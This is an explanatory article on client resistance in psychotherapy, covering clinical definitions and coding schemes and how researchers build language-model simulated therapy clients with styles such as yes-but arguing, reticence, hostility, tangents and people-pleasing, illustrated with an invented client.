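# Client resistance styles in simulated therapy patients

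## What is client resistance, and why do therapists practise for it?

Client resistance is behaviour by a person in psychotherapy that avoids, blocks or deflects what the therapist is trying to do. A client may argue with every suggestion, answer in single words, attack the therapist's competence, change the subject, or agree politely without believing what the therapist says. Clinicians have written about such behaviour since Sigmund Freud, but they still disagree about what causes it, and some would stop using the word "resistance".

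Since 2024, researchers have also tried to reproduce client resistance in software by instructing or training large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to play therapy clients. Trainee therapists practise on these simulated clients, and developers use them to test chatbots that act as therapists. Both uses require simulated clients to be difficult in the ways real people are, but language models tend to be too cooperative. In *Beyond Compliance*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe existing simulators as more open, receptive and emotionally stable than real clients. Anyone who wants to correct this must first define resistance, and the clinical literature offers several conflicting definitions.

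### The therapy that clients resist

Much of the work on simulated clients assumes cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a structured talking treatment that grew out of the psychiatrist Aaron Beck's work in the 1960s. CBT is based on the idea that distress depends heavily on how a person interprets events. Suppose a student gets a low mark on an essay and immediately thinks, "I'm going to fail the degree." This is an automatic thought, which comes quickly and involuntarily, and which the student treats as fact. It also contains a cognitive distortion, or biased pattern of thinking, because the student jumps from a small setback to catastrophe. A core belief, such as "I am incompetent," may underlie the thought. Core beliefs are broad, long-held convictions about oneself, other people or the world.

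Therapists often assemble these pieces on a one-page form called the Cognitive Conceptualization Diagram, which the psychologist Judith Beck developed. The upper part records the client's history, core beliefs, the rules that follow from them ("if I don't get top marks, I'm a failure") and habitual ways of coping. The lower part takes a few typical situations and records the automatic thought each one triggers, what that thought means to the client, and the emotion and behaviour that follow. For the student, the situation would be the low mark, the automatic thought "I'm going to fail", its meaning "I'm incompetent", the emotion dread, and the behaviour putting off the next essay. A completed diagram is short and structured, so it is convenient to use in a language model's instructions.

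To test the thought, the therapist asks what evidence supports it, what counts against it, whether there is another explanation for the mark, and what outcome is most realistic. The client does most of the reasoning. Many therapists ask the client to rate how strongly they believe the thought, from 0 to 100, before and after testing it. The therapist and client may also agree on an experiment, such as showing the tutor a draft. If the evidence goes against the thought, they work out a more balanced one together.

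The client can decline each of these steps. The student can answer that the tutor is only being kind, or can say "I suppose so" and leave still holding the belief. *Comparing Therapist Responsivity to Resistance Markers in Cognitive-Behavioural Therapy and Motivational Interviewing* (Hara, 2020) reviews studies that found more resistance in CBT than in more supportive approaches. One proposed explanation is that CBT therapists often become more directive just when the client pushes back.

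*Using Thin Slicing to Detect Client Resistance in Psychotherapy* (Shekarak Ghashghaei, 2023) cites studies that found resistance takes up only 12% to 20% of a CBT session. But it is much more closely related to outcome than that small share suggests. In one of those studies, of CBT for anxiety, early resistance accounted for 32% of the variance in how much clients' worry had fallen by the end of treatment, and 23% a year later. These are correlations, and clients who argue early may be people the treatment would have helped less anyway. Mitchell's *Resistant Clients*, however, cites several studies that linked successful therapy to increases in resistance, and very low resistance to poor results. Mitchell concludes that clients can resist too little as well as too much. If that is right, a simulated client who never resists is a poor model even of a client who is doing well.

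### Definitions and coding systems

One common definition treats resistance as avoiding or reducing the self-disclosure that the interviewer asks for, because disclosing makes the client uncomfortable or anxious. Liu and colleagues credit this definition to the counselling researcher Akira Otani, who published a classification of resistant behaviour in 1989. Watson, in *Addressing Client Resistance*, quotes almost the same words from a 1979 book on interviewing by Benjamin Pope. The definition suits silence and evasion well, but it is a poor fit for a client who discloses everything and rejects every suggestion.

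Otani's classification, which contains 22 forms of resistance, is wider than the definition. Writers on simulated clients usually need three of its groups. In the first, the client limits how much they say, through silence, pauses or minimal talk. In the second, the client controls the content, with small talk, abstract theorising or rumination about the past. The third concerns the style of response, and includes discounting what the counsellor says, flattering the counsellor, making false promises and leaving a disclosure to the last minute. Watson lists a fourth group, logistic management, which includes missed appointments, unpaid bills and requests for personal favours. This group mostly doesn't apply to a simulated client who exists for one text conversation and so has no appointments to miss.

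A second tradition, which began with observers coding recorded sessions, defines resistance by its direction. In *Observation of client resistance*, Chamberlain, Patterson and colleagues (1984) coded videotapes from the beginning, middle and end of treatment for 27 families with child management problems, only 18 of which finished. Resistance scores varied with the phase of treatment, the probability of completing it and therapists' ratings of the outcome, which the system's developers considered moderate support for it. A US government manual, the Center for Substance Abuse Treatment's *Enhancing Motivation for Change in Substance Abuse Treatment* (1999), prints a version adapted for addiction counselling that sorts resistance into arguing, interrupting, denying and ignoring.

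The psychologist Henny Westra and colleagues revised the code in 2009. Their manual, which Shekarak Ghashghaei reprints, counts as resistance any behaviour that opposes, diverts or blocks the direction the therapist sets. Coding takes judgement, because the coder must work out what the therapist is trying to do and then decide whether the client's reply goes along with it. "I don't know" is cooperative if the client has considered the question, but resistant if the client snaps it out. Similarly, if the therapist remarks that an exercise may sound frightening and asks for the client's thoughts, a client who voices doubts is following the therapist's lead. The same doubts count as resistance once the therapist has made it plain that the client ought to go ahead. The manual also counts polite agreement as resistance when the tone of a "sure" or "sounds good" shows that the client doesn't really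 agree.

Typed conversation removes tone of voice. In *RECAP*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the older schemes for text counselling, with 13 behaviours in four groups. They dropped interrupting, which has no obvious equivalent when people take turns typing. Trained annotators labelled 23,930 client messages from a Chinese counselling platform. Their agreement was 0.72 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. So trained readers can recognise resistance in writing fairly consistently, provided they see the counsellor's preceding turn.

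A third approach starts from the relationship between therapist and client. Their alliance is their working bond and their agreement on goals and tasks, and therapists call a strain in it an alliance rupture. The Rupture Resolution Rating System (3RS) divides ruptures into withdrawal, where the client moves away from the therapist or from their own experience, and confrontation, where the client moves against the therapist or the treatment. Lee, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used the 3RS to test chatbots in *Can LLMs identify and repair ruptures?* and list seven markers for each type. Withdrawal markers include denial, minimal response, self-criticism and deferential behaviour, in which the client complies without agreeing. Confrontation markers include defensiveness, efforts to control and complaints.

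The schemes place familiar behaviours differently, and the matches below are approximate.

| Client behaviour | Otani's groups, in Watson | Center for Substance Abuse Treatment | Li and colleagues | 3RS, in Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects each suggestion with "yes, but" | Style: discounting | Denying: disagreeing | Denying: disagreeing | Confrontation: rejecting intervention |
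| Says very little | Quantity: minimal talk | Ignoring: no response | Avoiding: minimum talk | Withdrawal: minimal response |
| Attacks the therapist's competence | Style: discounting | Arguing: discounting | Arguing: discounting | Confrontation: complaint about the therapist |
| Wanders off the subject | Content: small talk | Ignoring: sidetracking | Ignoring: sidetracking | Withdrawal: avoidant storytelling |
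| Agrees without meaning it | Style: false promising | No category | No category | Withdrawal: deferential |

Insincere agreement, in the last row, is missing from the scheme designed for text, probably because a message that reads "yes, that makes sense" gives an annotator no evidence of insincerity. A developer who builds simulated clients from that scheme alone will get clients who argue or evade, but none who agree insincerely.

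The psychiatrist Eric Berne (1964) described the "yes, but" pattern in the first row in *Why Don't You – Yes But*, an entry in his book *Games People Play*. He presented it as the exchange that first suggested the idea of psychological games, meaning recurring transactions with a concealed payoff. In the opening example, a woman complains that her husband insists on doing the household repairs and does them badly. When a companion asks why he doesn't take a carpentry course, her reply begins "Yes, but". Berne thought such a player didn't want a solution, and that the payoff was turning down one proposal after another until the helpers had none left. He considered it the most common game at parties and in groups of every kind, including therapy groups. Later coding manuals include the behaviour but not his theory about its motive. A model simulating a client can likewise produce the phrase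 "yes, but" without any account of what the client gains from it.

### Does resistance belong to the client?

According to *Is Resistance Dead?* in Psychotherapy Networker, Freud explained patients' reluctance to accept his theories as an attempt to avoid threatening information, and for decades afterwards few people encouraged therapists to examine their own part in it. The weakness of this view is that therapists can't tell when they are wrong, because a patient who rejects a mistaken interpretation looks the same as one who rejects a correct one. A simulator based on Freud's view would include a guarded subject in the client's history and make the client more resistant as the conversation approached it.

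Reactance research still treats resistance as a trait, but one that the therapist can trigger. Reactance is the urge to restore a freedom that someone seems to be threatening. The psychologist Larry Beutler and colleagues treated it as a fairly stable difference between people, and recommended less directive therapy for clients who have a lot of it. In a simulated client, this trait would be a fixed sensitivity in the profile that multiplies the pressure the therapist applies. Two clients with different sensitivities might behave identically with a therapist who listens patiently, but very differently with one who assigns homework.

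Observational studies show that a therapist's behaviour can affect client resistance immediately. *Therapist behavior as a determinant for client resistance* (Patterson and Forgatch, 1985) found that clients were more likely to be noncompliant immediately after a therapist taught or confronted them, and less likely after the therapist facilitated or supported. *A functional analysis of resistance during parent training therapy* (Patterson and Chamberlain, 1994) reviewed work on the families of 70 children and found that therapists' efforts to intervene produced immediate resistance from parents, which then changed what the therapists did. Parents with more psychological problems also resisted more. This last result is hard to reconcile with the claim that therapists cause all resistance. Mahrer, Murphy and colleagues came close to that claim, and described their own stance as provocative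 and rather extreme.

Steve de Shazer, one of the founders of solution-focused therapy, went further and declared the concept of resistance dead in a 1984 paper. He argued that every client has a particular way of cooperating, and that a therapist who sees resistance has not yet found that way. Kottler (1992), in *The Nature of Resistance*, reports a similar view from the family therapist Jay Haley, who held that clients want to change but do not know how. Kottler's own cases lend this some support. In one, a young woman keeps answering "I don't know", with growing exasperation, when the therapist asks about her feelings, because she cannot put them into words. A simulator built on de Shazer's principle would have no resistance setting. It would hold the client's goals, abilities and preferred ways of working, and the simulated client would refuse suggestions that did not fit them. But this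 may only rename the problem, since the trainee still has to face someone who turns the suggestion down.

Motivational interviewing, a counselling style that began in addiction treatment, divides resistance into sustain talk and discord. *Enhancing Motivation for Change in Substance Use Disorder Treatment* (2019), from SAMHSA, the US agency for substance abuse and mental health services, states that resistance is an expression of ambivalence and not a client trait. Sustain talk is whatever the client says in favour of staying the same, such as "drinking is the only thing that relaxes me", and is normal in anyone who is of two minds about changing. Discord is friction with the counsellor, such as "you have no idea what my life is like", and is a sign that the counsellor should change direction or listen more carefully. A counsellor who argues for change can create discord, which often brings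 out more sustain talk.

This is probably the most useful of the views for anyone building a simulator, because it requires tracking two quantities that can change separately. When a trainee stops persuading and starts reflecting back what the client says, the friction should ease within a few turns, but the client's wish to go on drinking may hardly change. A single resistance score cannot represent that difference. A simulated client who resists at a constant rate is even worse, because it responds the same way to clumsy and skilful replies and so teaches the trainee that technique makes no difference.

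### Why practise, and on whom?

Therapists are not very good at noticing resistance while it is happening. In a 2015 study by Kimberley Hara and colleagues, which Shekarak Ghashghaei describes, CBT therapists rated their clients' resistance after sessions, and trained coders rated the same sessions. The two sets of ratings agreed to some extent, but only the coders' ratings strongly predicted clients' symptoms after treatment; the therapists' ratings did not predict them. The signals may not be very subtle. Shekarak Ghashghaei showed 17 people with no psychotherapy training 40 clips of 90 seconds each, half of which contained resistance, and their ratings differed between the two kinds. Their ratings of the resistance clips also correlated at 0.59 with experts' scores for the entire session, compared with 0.05 for the other clips. Annoyance, anger and frustration were the best clues. However,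 the sample was only 20 clients, and the raters only had to watch video, whereas a therapist also has to conduct the session.

Therapists need to respond well to resistance as well as notice it, because the natural response tends to make things worse. Shekarak Ghashghaei also recounts a 2005 experiment by Francis and colleagues in which practitioners interviewed an actor playing a smoker with mixed feelings about quitting. The practitioners became more confrontational when the actor showed high resistance. Because they were randomly assigned to different levels of resistance, the client's behaviour must have caused the difference. Training appears to help. Hara compared how therapists behaved during disagreements with anxious clients. Those who had learned CBT together with motivational interviewing were warmer and less hostile than those who had learned CBT alone, and that difference statistically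 accounted for part of their clients' better results a year after treatment.

Trainees have traditionally practised on each other. In peer role play, one student plays the therapist and another the client, often with a third observing, and afterwards they discuss how it went. This costs almost nothing, and the student playing the client learns how it feels to receive an intervention. But classmates know the technique, can see where the questions are leading and usually want their friend to do well, so they tend to stop resisting at about the point where the exercise requires it. Few students can stay hostile or convincingly silent for half an hour with someone they know socially. They also play a narrow range of clients, mostly people like themselves.

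The more expensive alternative is the standardised patient, an actor or trained layperson who portrays the same case for one trainee after another. Medical schools developed the method in the 1960s, and therapy programmes borrowed it. A standardised patient is a stranger, can stay angry, and gives every trainee roughly the same problem, so trainees can be compared and examined. The Francis experiment depended on this consistency. But someone must recruit, train, schedule and pay the actors, so a trainee may meet only a few in a whole course, and performances drift over a long day. A deeper problem is that the more closely the actor keeps to the script, the less the client's resistance can depend on what the trainee does, and the evidence on confronting and supporting suggests that this dependence is what trainees need to learn.

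Both methods also provide too little feedback. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-dimensional Assessment and Explainable Feedback for Counselor Responses to Client Resistance*, describe ordinary supervision as sparse, retrospective and dependent on an expert's availability, so that novices keep repeating habits that reinforce resistance. They trained a language model to rate counsellors' replies to resistant clients on four qualities, including respect for the client's autonomy, and to explain each rating. In a controlled experiment with 43 counsellors, those who received the model's feedback improved their replies significantly more than those who did not. The experiment measured the quality of the replies but not client outcomes.

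## What does each resistance style look like in a simulated client?

Much of the resistance that developers write into simulated clients resembles one of five styles: yes-but arguing, guarded reticence, hostility, tangential talk and people-pleasing. Developers' own lists differ from this one and from each other. A style is a way of talking, separate from what the client believes, so two clients can hold the same belief with equal conviction and sound very different.

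The resistance styles are easiest to compare when the client stays the same and only the way she talks changes. Ruth, the client in the examples below, is invented, and so are her replies. Her manager has sent back a report and asked for changes. She thinks "I'll be fired", and behind that thought is the core belief "I am incompetent". Neither that belief nor pressure at work is unusual in a simulated client. In *Patient-Ψ*, Wang, Milani and colleagues (2024) based a client simulator for CBT trainees on 106 cases that two psychologists wrote. The belief "I am incompetent" appears in 40 of the cases, and 20 concern pressure at work.

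A few facts about Ruth also stay fixed. Her manager made eleven comments on her report but liked her analysis. Her March review was good. The firm dismissed a colleague, Pauline, last autumn. Ruth hasn't opened the report since it came back and has told nobody.

The therapist asks, "What evidence do you have that you'll be fired?" If Ruth were not resisting, she might say, "Well, he made eleven comments. He did like the analysis, and my review in March was good. But when I saw all those comments I thought, they've finally noticed I can't do this." This is roughly the style Wang and colleagues call plain. It gives the therapist evidence for and against her fear, and a first hint of her core belief. Each resistant reply leaves out some of this.

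### Yes-but arguing

"He liked the analysis, yes, but that's the easy part. And my review was good, but that was before the new director came."

The verbal sign is a concession followed immediately by a reversal. Ruth stays on the subject, may be friendly, and responds to whatever the therapist said last, so the conversation can feel productive for a while. Over several turns, though, she keeps raising new objections to support the same conclusion. If it turns out that the new director also praised her, for example, she will find another reason to hold it.

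This suggests that the thought is based on Ruth's belief that she is incompetent, which she hasn't mentioned, rather than on any of her objections. Discussing directors and reviews keeps her and the therapist from examining that belief. It also protects Ruth from hoping that she will keep her job and then finding out she was wrong. Liu and colleagues suggest that people also cling to their own views in this way to keep control and avoid being influenced.

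A therapist facing this style naturally wants to find better evidence and make a strong counterargument, but Ruth then has to rehearse the case for her dismissal more thoroughly than before. It would probably be more useful to leave the evidence for a moment and ask Ruth what it would mean about her if the manager did want her gone.

### Guarded reticence

"I don't know. He just wanted some changes."

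A reticent client answers exactly the question put to her, uses vague words such as "stuff" and "fine", and adds nothing unless the therapist asks again. Her answers are short and true, and they contain nothing the therapist could test. In person, the therapist would also notice her pauses, but a text-only client has to write something at every turn, so brevity and vagueness have to stand in for silence.

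Reticence protects a client from exposure. *PATIENTACT* (Sabour, Ng and colleagues, 2026) includes a sample profile that gives a believable history for it. At 13, the client tried to tell a caregiver that she was overwhelmed, and the caregiver told her she was being dramatic. She now keeps strong feelings to herself until she is sure nobody will dismiss them. If Ruth has learned to hold back in a similar way, the therapist cannot tell whether her worry is mild or constant, or why a request for changes makes her expect to lose her job.

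When a client says so little, a therapist is tempted to suggest the answers. The therapist asks, "Are you worried he thinks you're incompetent?" and Ruth replies, "I guess so." The therapist has now written down the correct belief, but can't tell whether Ruth recognised it or just wanted the questions to stop.

### Hostility

"Evidence? I've just told you I'm about to lose my job and you're asking me for evidence. Have you actually done this before?"

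Here Ruth answers a question with a question and changes the subject from the manager to the therapist. Sarcasm and sweeping criticism of therapy are other common signs. According to Liu and colleagues, a client who questions the practitioner's competence is projecting anxiety onto the practitioner, which keeps the client's own conflicts from being explored. That reading fits Ruth fairly well, since she fears her manager has seen incompetence in her. But she may also be annoyed because the question came too soon, and a therapist should consider that possibility first.

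Anger makes a client's fear harder to notice. The client in Sabour and colleagues' profile finds irritability easier to show than fear or need, and the same may be true of Ruth. A therapist who responds only to the anger may recite credentials, or argue back, as practitioners did in the Francis experiment. Another may apologise and drop the subject. That feels kinder, but Ruth learns that anger ends difficult conversations, and her thought about the manager goes unexamined.

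### Tangential talk

"Well, he sent it at ten past five, which is typical. He's been like that since the office move. The move was a disaster, they lost half the chairs and Pauline hurt her back, and then of course they let her go in the autumn, so now nobody can work the printer."

Ruth begins to answer and then drifts from one association to the next. Her details get finer and less relevant, and the therapist can't easily find a chance to speak. Ruth may not realize she is avoiding anything. Liu and colleagues describe this as an unconscious effort to keep the core conflict out of the conversation.

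Ruth says a great deal, but the therapist still doesn't know why she thinks she will be fired. Her best evidence is among the details, because the firm did dismiss someone, Pauline. A therapist who enjoys the story of the office move will follow it, especially as Ruth seems comfortable telling it, while one who treats everything she says as irrelevant will interrupt, repeat the question and miss the mention of Pauline. The therapist can return to the question through something Ruth brought up herself ("You said they let Pauline go").

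### People-pleasing

"Oh, that's a really good question. No, you're right, there isn't any, is there? I'm just being silly. I feel better already, actually."

The therapist never claimed that there was no evidence. Ruth guessed that the therapist thought so and agreed, too quickly to have considered the question. She also praises the therapist, plays down her own trouble and gives no details. A clinician whom Wang and colleagues interviewed called such clients "people pleasers", who say what they think the therapist wants to hear.

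Ruth is trying to keep the therapist's approval. Because she believes she is incompetent, she may see therapy as another task she could fail, and being an easy client as a way to pass. Her belief and her unspoken disagreement are as strong as before. The obvious mistake is to take her at her word, record that the thought has weakened and move on. With the other four styles, the therapist has some sense that the session is going badly, but Ruth's sessions seem to go well, so a trainee is unlikely to notice the mistake unless somebody points it out.

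### How simulator builders classify the same replies

Several groups have built styles like these into simulated clients, but they classify them differently. Liu and colleagues use five types of resistance in ResistClient, a model trained to reason about a client's motives before it replies. Sabour and colleagues use seven patterns, drawn from Otani's classification, in PatientAct, where the client's trust in the therapist determines what the client discloses. The table compares both with the Patient-Ψ styles and with the rupture markers that Lee and colleagues list. The matches are approximate and based on the published descriptions.

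| Style | Patient-Ψ | ResistClient | PatientAct | Rupture markers (3RS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-but arguing | No style of its own; nearest is upset, which includes dismissing suggestions | Controlling: clings to own views, disregards input | No close match; nearest is defensiveness | Rejecting intervention |
| Guarded reticence | Reserved: brief, vague or evasive answers | Compliant if vague or perfunctory; avoidant if the client evades a direct question | Minimal talk, or superficial | Minimal response |
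| Hostility | Upset: anger, arguing, criticism | Emotional if angry; defensive if sarcastic or doubting the therapist's competence | Hostility | Complaint about the therapist |
| Tangential talk | Tangent; verbose if long but on the subject | Avoidant: unrelated topics, excessive information | Irrelevant talk | Avoidant storytelling |
| People-pleasing | Pleasing: agrees readily, plays down problems | Compliant: superficial cooperation | Compliance without engagement | Deferential |

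The disagreement over how to classify vague answers matters because each category implies a different motive. Wang and colleagues' reserved client is sceptical or distrustful of the therapist. The client whom Liu and colleagues consider prone to compliant resistance fears conflict or rejection. Either client could say, "I don't know. He just wanted some changes." But if Ruth distrusts the therapist, the therapist should slow down and earn her trust, whereas if she fears conflict, she needs to learn that disagreeing is safe. A trainee who practised with only one of these simulators would learn only one of these responses.

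Yes-but arguing fits poorly into almost all of these categories. To get it from Patient-Ψ, a developer has to choose the upset style, which also makes the client angry and distrustful, although many yes-but clients are quite pleasant. In PatientAct the nearest pattern is defensiveness, which Sabour and colleagues define as justifying, denying or explaining away problems. Ruth instead insists that she has a problem and explains away the evidence against it. The controlling type in ResistClient is closer, but it also covers interrupting and dominating the conversation. Only the rupture marker "rejecting intervention" describes what she does without also giving her a temperament.

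The schemes disagree even more about crying. Suppose Ruth responds to the question about evidence by bursting into tears and saying that she can't do anything right. Liu and colleagues class sadness, emotional breakdown and despair, along with anger, as emotional resistance, on the theory that the client is discharging emotion to avoid a deeper pain. Sabour and colleagues class expressing and experiencing emotions in the session as affective exploration, which they do not treat as resistance. Most therapists would probably want to know what happened next before choosing between these. If Ruth can go on to say what she finds so painful, crying has helped her express the belief.

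This is partly because the builders classify resistance by different things. The Patient-Ψ styles describe how a client sounds, whereas the ResistClient types pair behaviour with a motive, typical triggers and the kind of client at risk. Liu and colleagues associate controlling resistance with direct advice and attempts at reframing, avoidant resistance with questions about core conflicts, and compliant resistance with open-ended prompts to explore further. "What evidence do you have?" could count as any of these triggers, so the profile has to determine how Ruth resists: controlling if her beliefs are rigid, avoidant if avoidance is her habit, and compliant if she dreads conflict. This has an advantage over picking a style from a list, since it gives the client a reason to talk as she does. But it also means that a count of "compliant" replies from one simulator cannot be compared with a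 count of "pleasing" replies from another.

### Virtual patients built on Satir's stances

Virginia Satir, an American family therapist, drew up a rather similar list for a different purpose, describing five ways people communicate under stress. The appeaser keeps the peace and suppresses their own opinions. The accuser attacks others, which hides their own insecurity. The rationalizer is detached and reasons at length. The distractor jumps between topics and draws attention away from the problem. The congruent type speaks openly and in a balanced way. The appeaser, accuser and distractor correspond fairly well to people-pleasing, hostility and tangential talk, but Satir's list has no separate type for guarded reticence.

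The rationalizer has no equivalent in Patient-Ψ. As a rationalizer, Ruth might say, "Requests for revision don't usually precede dismissal, but the sector is contracting and my role doesn't bring in revenue, so objectively the risk is material." This is close to yes-but arguing, except that she could keep going without a suggestion to argue against. She analyzes the risk but doesn't express her fear. Sabour and colleagues call this intellectualizing, and the corresponding rupture marker is abstract communication.

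*Modeling Challenging Patient Interactions* (Bodonhelyi, Stegemann-Philipps et al., 2025) uses GPT-4 to simulate an accuser and a rationalizer for medical communication training. Both are 53-year-old men who don't want to hear that their symptoms have a psychological component. The accuser, Gerhard Anton, is a bus driver who has had hip and shoulder pain since a car accident two years ago. The rationalizer, Andreas Petersen, is a manager in the car industry who is depressed and burnt out but suspects a vitamin B12 deficiency.

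Each patient's prompt opens with a system message that gives the essentials of the role. A case description follows as an "author's note", with 45 fields for matters such as job, diet and medical history. The software keeps reinserting this note six messages before the user's latest one, so that it stays near the end of the conversation. A few fields describe the patient's resistance style, including mood, topics to avoid and how he reacts when things don't go his way. The patient's first message also includes thoughts that go to the model but are hidden from the user. Anton's greeting is a plain hello, but in the hidden text he wonders why he had to come and why his family doctor can't find anything.

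At first, the simulated patients kept to their style for only four to six prompts before drifting towards a neutral tone. The team fixed this by adding more detailed entries for mood and situation. Sample replies in the accuser's voice kept the style stable, but the model repeated them almost word for word, even when it had four to choose from. Stage directions led to frequent quiet sighs, and sometimes the patient hit the table or slammed the door. Satir's descriptions of the accuser were too extreme for a medical consultation, so the team softened them and left the field for aggressiveness unspecified.

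Resistance to therapy caused the opposite problem. Early versions of the patients refused to consider it even after ten exchanges with expert testers using professional techniques. The team then wrote conditional replies into the prompt. If the doctor explains how stress can produce physical symptoms, the patient is sceptical but may agree to try therapy. If the explanation is poor, he refuses. Bodonhelyi and colleagues report that the patients would consider therapy only after the user had also validated their feelings, but their figures leave some doubt. Five participants addressed the rationalizer's feelings, while seven suggested psychotherapy and he accepted. If he accepted it from all seven, at least two persuaded him without addressing his feelings. This may be because the sample replies mention the explanation but not the feelings.

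At a psychosomatic medicine congress, 14 professionals talked to the accuser and 15 to the rationalizer, for about 15 minutes each. They rated the authenticity of the accuser's style at 3.8 out of 5 and the rationalizer's at 3.7. Most participants identified the rationalizer, but three said that the accuser had none of Satir's five styles. Those who chose a wrong style for the accuser mostly took him for a rationalizer or for the congruent type, which is Satir's model of healthy communication. The softened prompt probably helped make him seem congruent.

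Participants also picked adjectives to describe the patients. For the accuser, 56.4% of their choices came from Satir's vocabulary for accusers. For the rationalizer, 41.5% came from the rationalizer vocabulary and the same share from the accuser vocabulary. Bodonhelyi and colleagues consider these figures satisfactory, but the second looks weak because participants found Petersen as much an accuser as a rationalizer. Both men stubbornly reject therapy, and participants may have been responding to that more than to the way either man talks.

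The team also used software to score the conversations for emotion and sentiment. On a nine-point scale where lower means more negative, the accuser's tone averaged 3.1 and the rationalizer's 4.0. The accuser was expected to score lower, but the two men also differ in illness. The accuser's highest-scoring words for the emotion "pain" included "pain" and "shoulder", which any patient with a painful shoulder would use. To measure style alone, the team would have needed to give the same man both styles, as with Ruth above.

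### Replies that are hard to classify

Even trained readers confuse the styles when they have only text. Lee and colleagues asked 22 mental health experts to label ruptures in short written dialogues. All seven experts who read a scenario meant to show defensiveness, a way of pushing back, labelled it minimal response, a way of pulling away. In another scenario, meant to show avoidant storytelling, which is pulling away, six of seven chose rejecting intervention, which is pushing back. The scenarios may partly explain these errors, since the dialogues were only about five turns long and the research team had fixed the correct labels beforehand. But someone who scores a conversation with a simulated client also has to work from written dialogue.

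**A justified objection.** Suppose the firm has just announced it will cut a third of Ruth's department. The therapist points to her good review, and she says, "Yes, but they're letting go of people with good reviews." Her reply has the same form as yes-but arguing, but she is supplying evidence, as the therapist asked. Under the coding manual by Westra and colleagues, a client who voices doubts when the therapist has invited them is cooperating. Two signs help distinguish a justified objection from yes-but arguing. The objection stays the same from one turn to the next, and Ruth can say what would change her mind, such as a list of the posts the firm means to keep.

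A simulated client makes this harder, because the facts exist only if somebody has written them down. If the profile doesn't mention redundancies, a model instructed to argue may well invent some mid-session, and nobody can then say whether the therapist was wrong to press on. A developer who wants trainees to learn the difference would need to write otherwise identical profiles with and without the redundancies. ResistClient describes controlling resistance as clinging to one's own views and disregarding input, and makes no exception for a client who is right.

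**Cultural reticence.** Short answers may be how a person usually talks to a professional. One expert in the study by Lee and colleagues said of a scenario labelled minimal response that, without knowing how the client usually answered, they could not tell whether the client had disengaged or was behaving normally. A therapist can best judge reticence against the client's baseline. If Ruth is just as brief about her weekend as about her manager, her short answers about her manager are weak evidence of resistance. A simulated session that begins with the problem and ends after a dozen turns gives the therapist hardly any chance to learn that baseline.

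Liu and colleagues report that compliant resistance was the most common type in their Chinese training conversations, with 1,277 of 3,355 resistance labels, and controlling resistance the rarest, with 116. They attribute this to the value Chinese clients place on harmony and respect for authority. The counts are poor evidence for that explanation, though it may well be true of Chinese counselling. A language model inserted the resistance into existing conversations and chose the type that seemed most plausible for each client, so the counts partly reflect how the model portrays Chinese clients. Liu and colleagues also warn that clients elsewhere may resist in different ways and proportions.

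Polite replies were also hard to label. When four counsellors relabelled a sample of these conversations without seeing the model's labels, their agreement with the model was only 0.58 on Cohen's kappa. One of the main reasons was that the model often marked cooperative replies as compliant resistance when the client sounded agreeable. Liu and colleagues then narrowed the definition so that agreement counts as resistance only if it actively hinders what the counsellor is trying to explore. After this and some other changes to the instructions, kappa rose to 0.72. Under the narrower definition, Ruth's "No, you're right, there isn't any, is there?" is resistant because it closes the question. If she had said "You're right, I hadn't thought about the March review", it would count as cooperation.

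**Verbosity that is not avoidance.** Some people need to tell a story from the beginning. Ruth might answer the question about evidence with a long account of an earlier report that went wrong, how the manager reacted, what he said to the team and why this week's comments sound the same to her. Every part of it bears on the question, and by the end the therapist knows why eleven comments frightened her. Sabour and colleagues put clients who narrate events in a category called recounting, separate from irrelevant talk. Wang and colleagues likewise separate the verbose client from the tangential one. ResistClient counts excessive or redundant information as avoidant resistance, so the label depends heavily on who decides what is excessive. A useful sign that Ruth is not avoiding the question is that she comes back to it, or can do so easily when the therapist asks.

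Simulated clients may not give trainees much practice at handling a client who talks at length. The instructions for Patient-Ψ limit every reply to five sentences, whatever the style, so even its verbose client never talks for long.

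## How did Patient-Ψ turn therapists' accounts into client styles?

Patient-Ψ introduced the approach of having a trainee pick a client's style from a menu. Wang and colleagues published it in November 2024, and later groups have copied its styles, criticised them or compared their own simulators with it. Carnegie Mellon University's *SCS-Created Tool Uses an LLM To Train Mental Health Professionals* traces the simulator to Zhiyu Zoey Chen, then a postdoctoral researcher there, who liked asking ChatGPT to play characters. When Chen learned how CBT therapists write down a patient's cognitive model, she thought of giving one to a language model and having it play the patient. A cognitive model records what a client believes but hardly anything about how the client talks, so the team consulted clinicians about that.

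### The interviews

Wang and colleagues interviewed twelve people: five master's students, a doctoral student, a postdoctoral fellow, three licensed social workers and two psychologists. They counted seven as experts, defined as people with a graduate degree who had worked with at least five patients. That threshold is low, although one interviewee had seen at least 1,500 patients.

All seven experts said that their CBT training had not prepared them adequately for practice. One explained that role play from manuals felt too tidy because what patients actually say is messy. Both groups then looked at a prototype of the training tool. Six of the seven experts wanted it to include different types of patient, and they mentioned several that a new therapist would find hard: oppositional patients, guarded patients, those who talk at length without answering, and those who go off on tangents. One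 expert added people pleasers.

The styles therefore come from clinicians' recollections of what makes a client difficult for a novice, not from coded sessions, and the pleasing style may rest on a single remark. Two clinical psychologists then wrote an instruction for each style, and the instructions include more than the interviewees described.

| What interviewees described | Style | What the instruction adds |
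|---|---|---|
| Oppositional | Upset | Anger, criticism, difficulty trusting the therapist |
| Talks at length, may not answer | Verbose | Makes it hard for the therapist to guide the conversation |
| Guarded, gives little information | Reserved | Distrust or scepticism; opens up with more prompting |
| Goes off on tangents | Tangent | Begins to answer first; needs redirection |
| Tells the therapist what they want to hear | Pleasing | Plays down symptoms, often seeks approval |
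| No difficulty | Plain | Nothing |

The change from "oppositional" to "upset" is why the style nearest to yes-but arguing comes with anger.

### From cognitive model to prompt

Wang and colleagues needed cases as well as styles. Privacy rules prevented them from obtaining real patients' cognitive models, so they had GPT-4 Turbo summarise CBT session transcripts from a subscription database. The two psychologists then wrote 106 new cases inspired by the summaries. Each case follows Judith Beck's diagram but covers only one situation. The core beliefs include some form of helplessness in 94 cases and some form of worthlessness in 15. No case includes "I don't deserve to live", although it is on the list of beliefs the psychologists used, so trainees won't meet a client who believes this.

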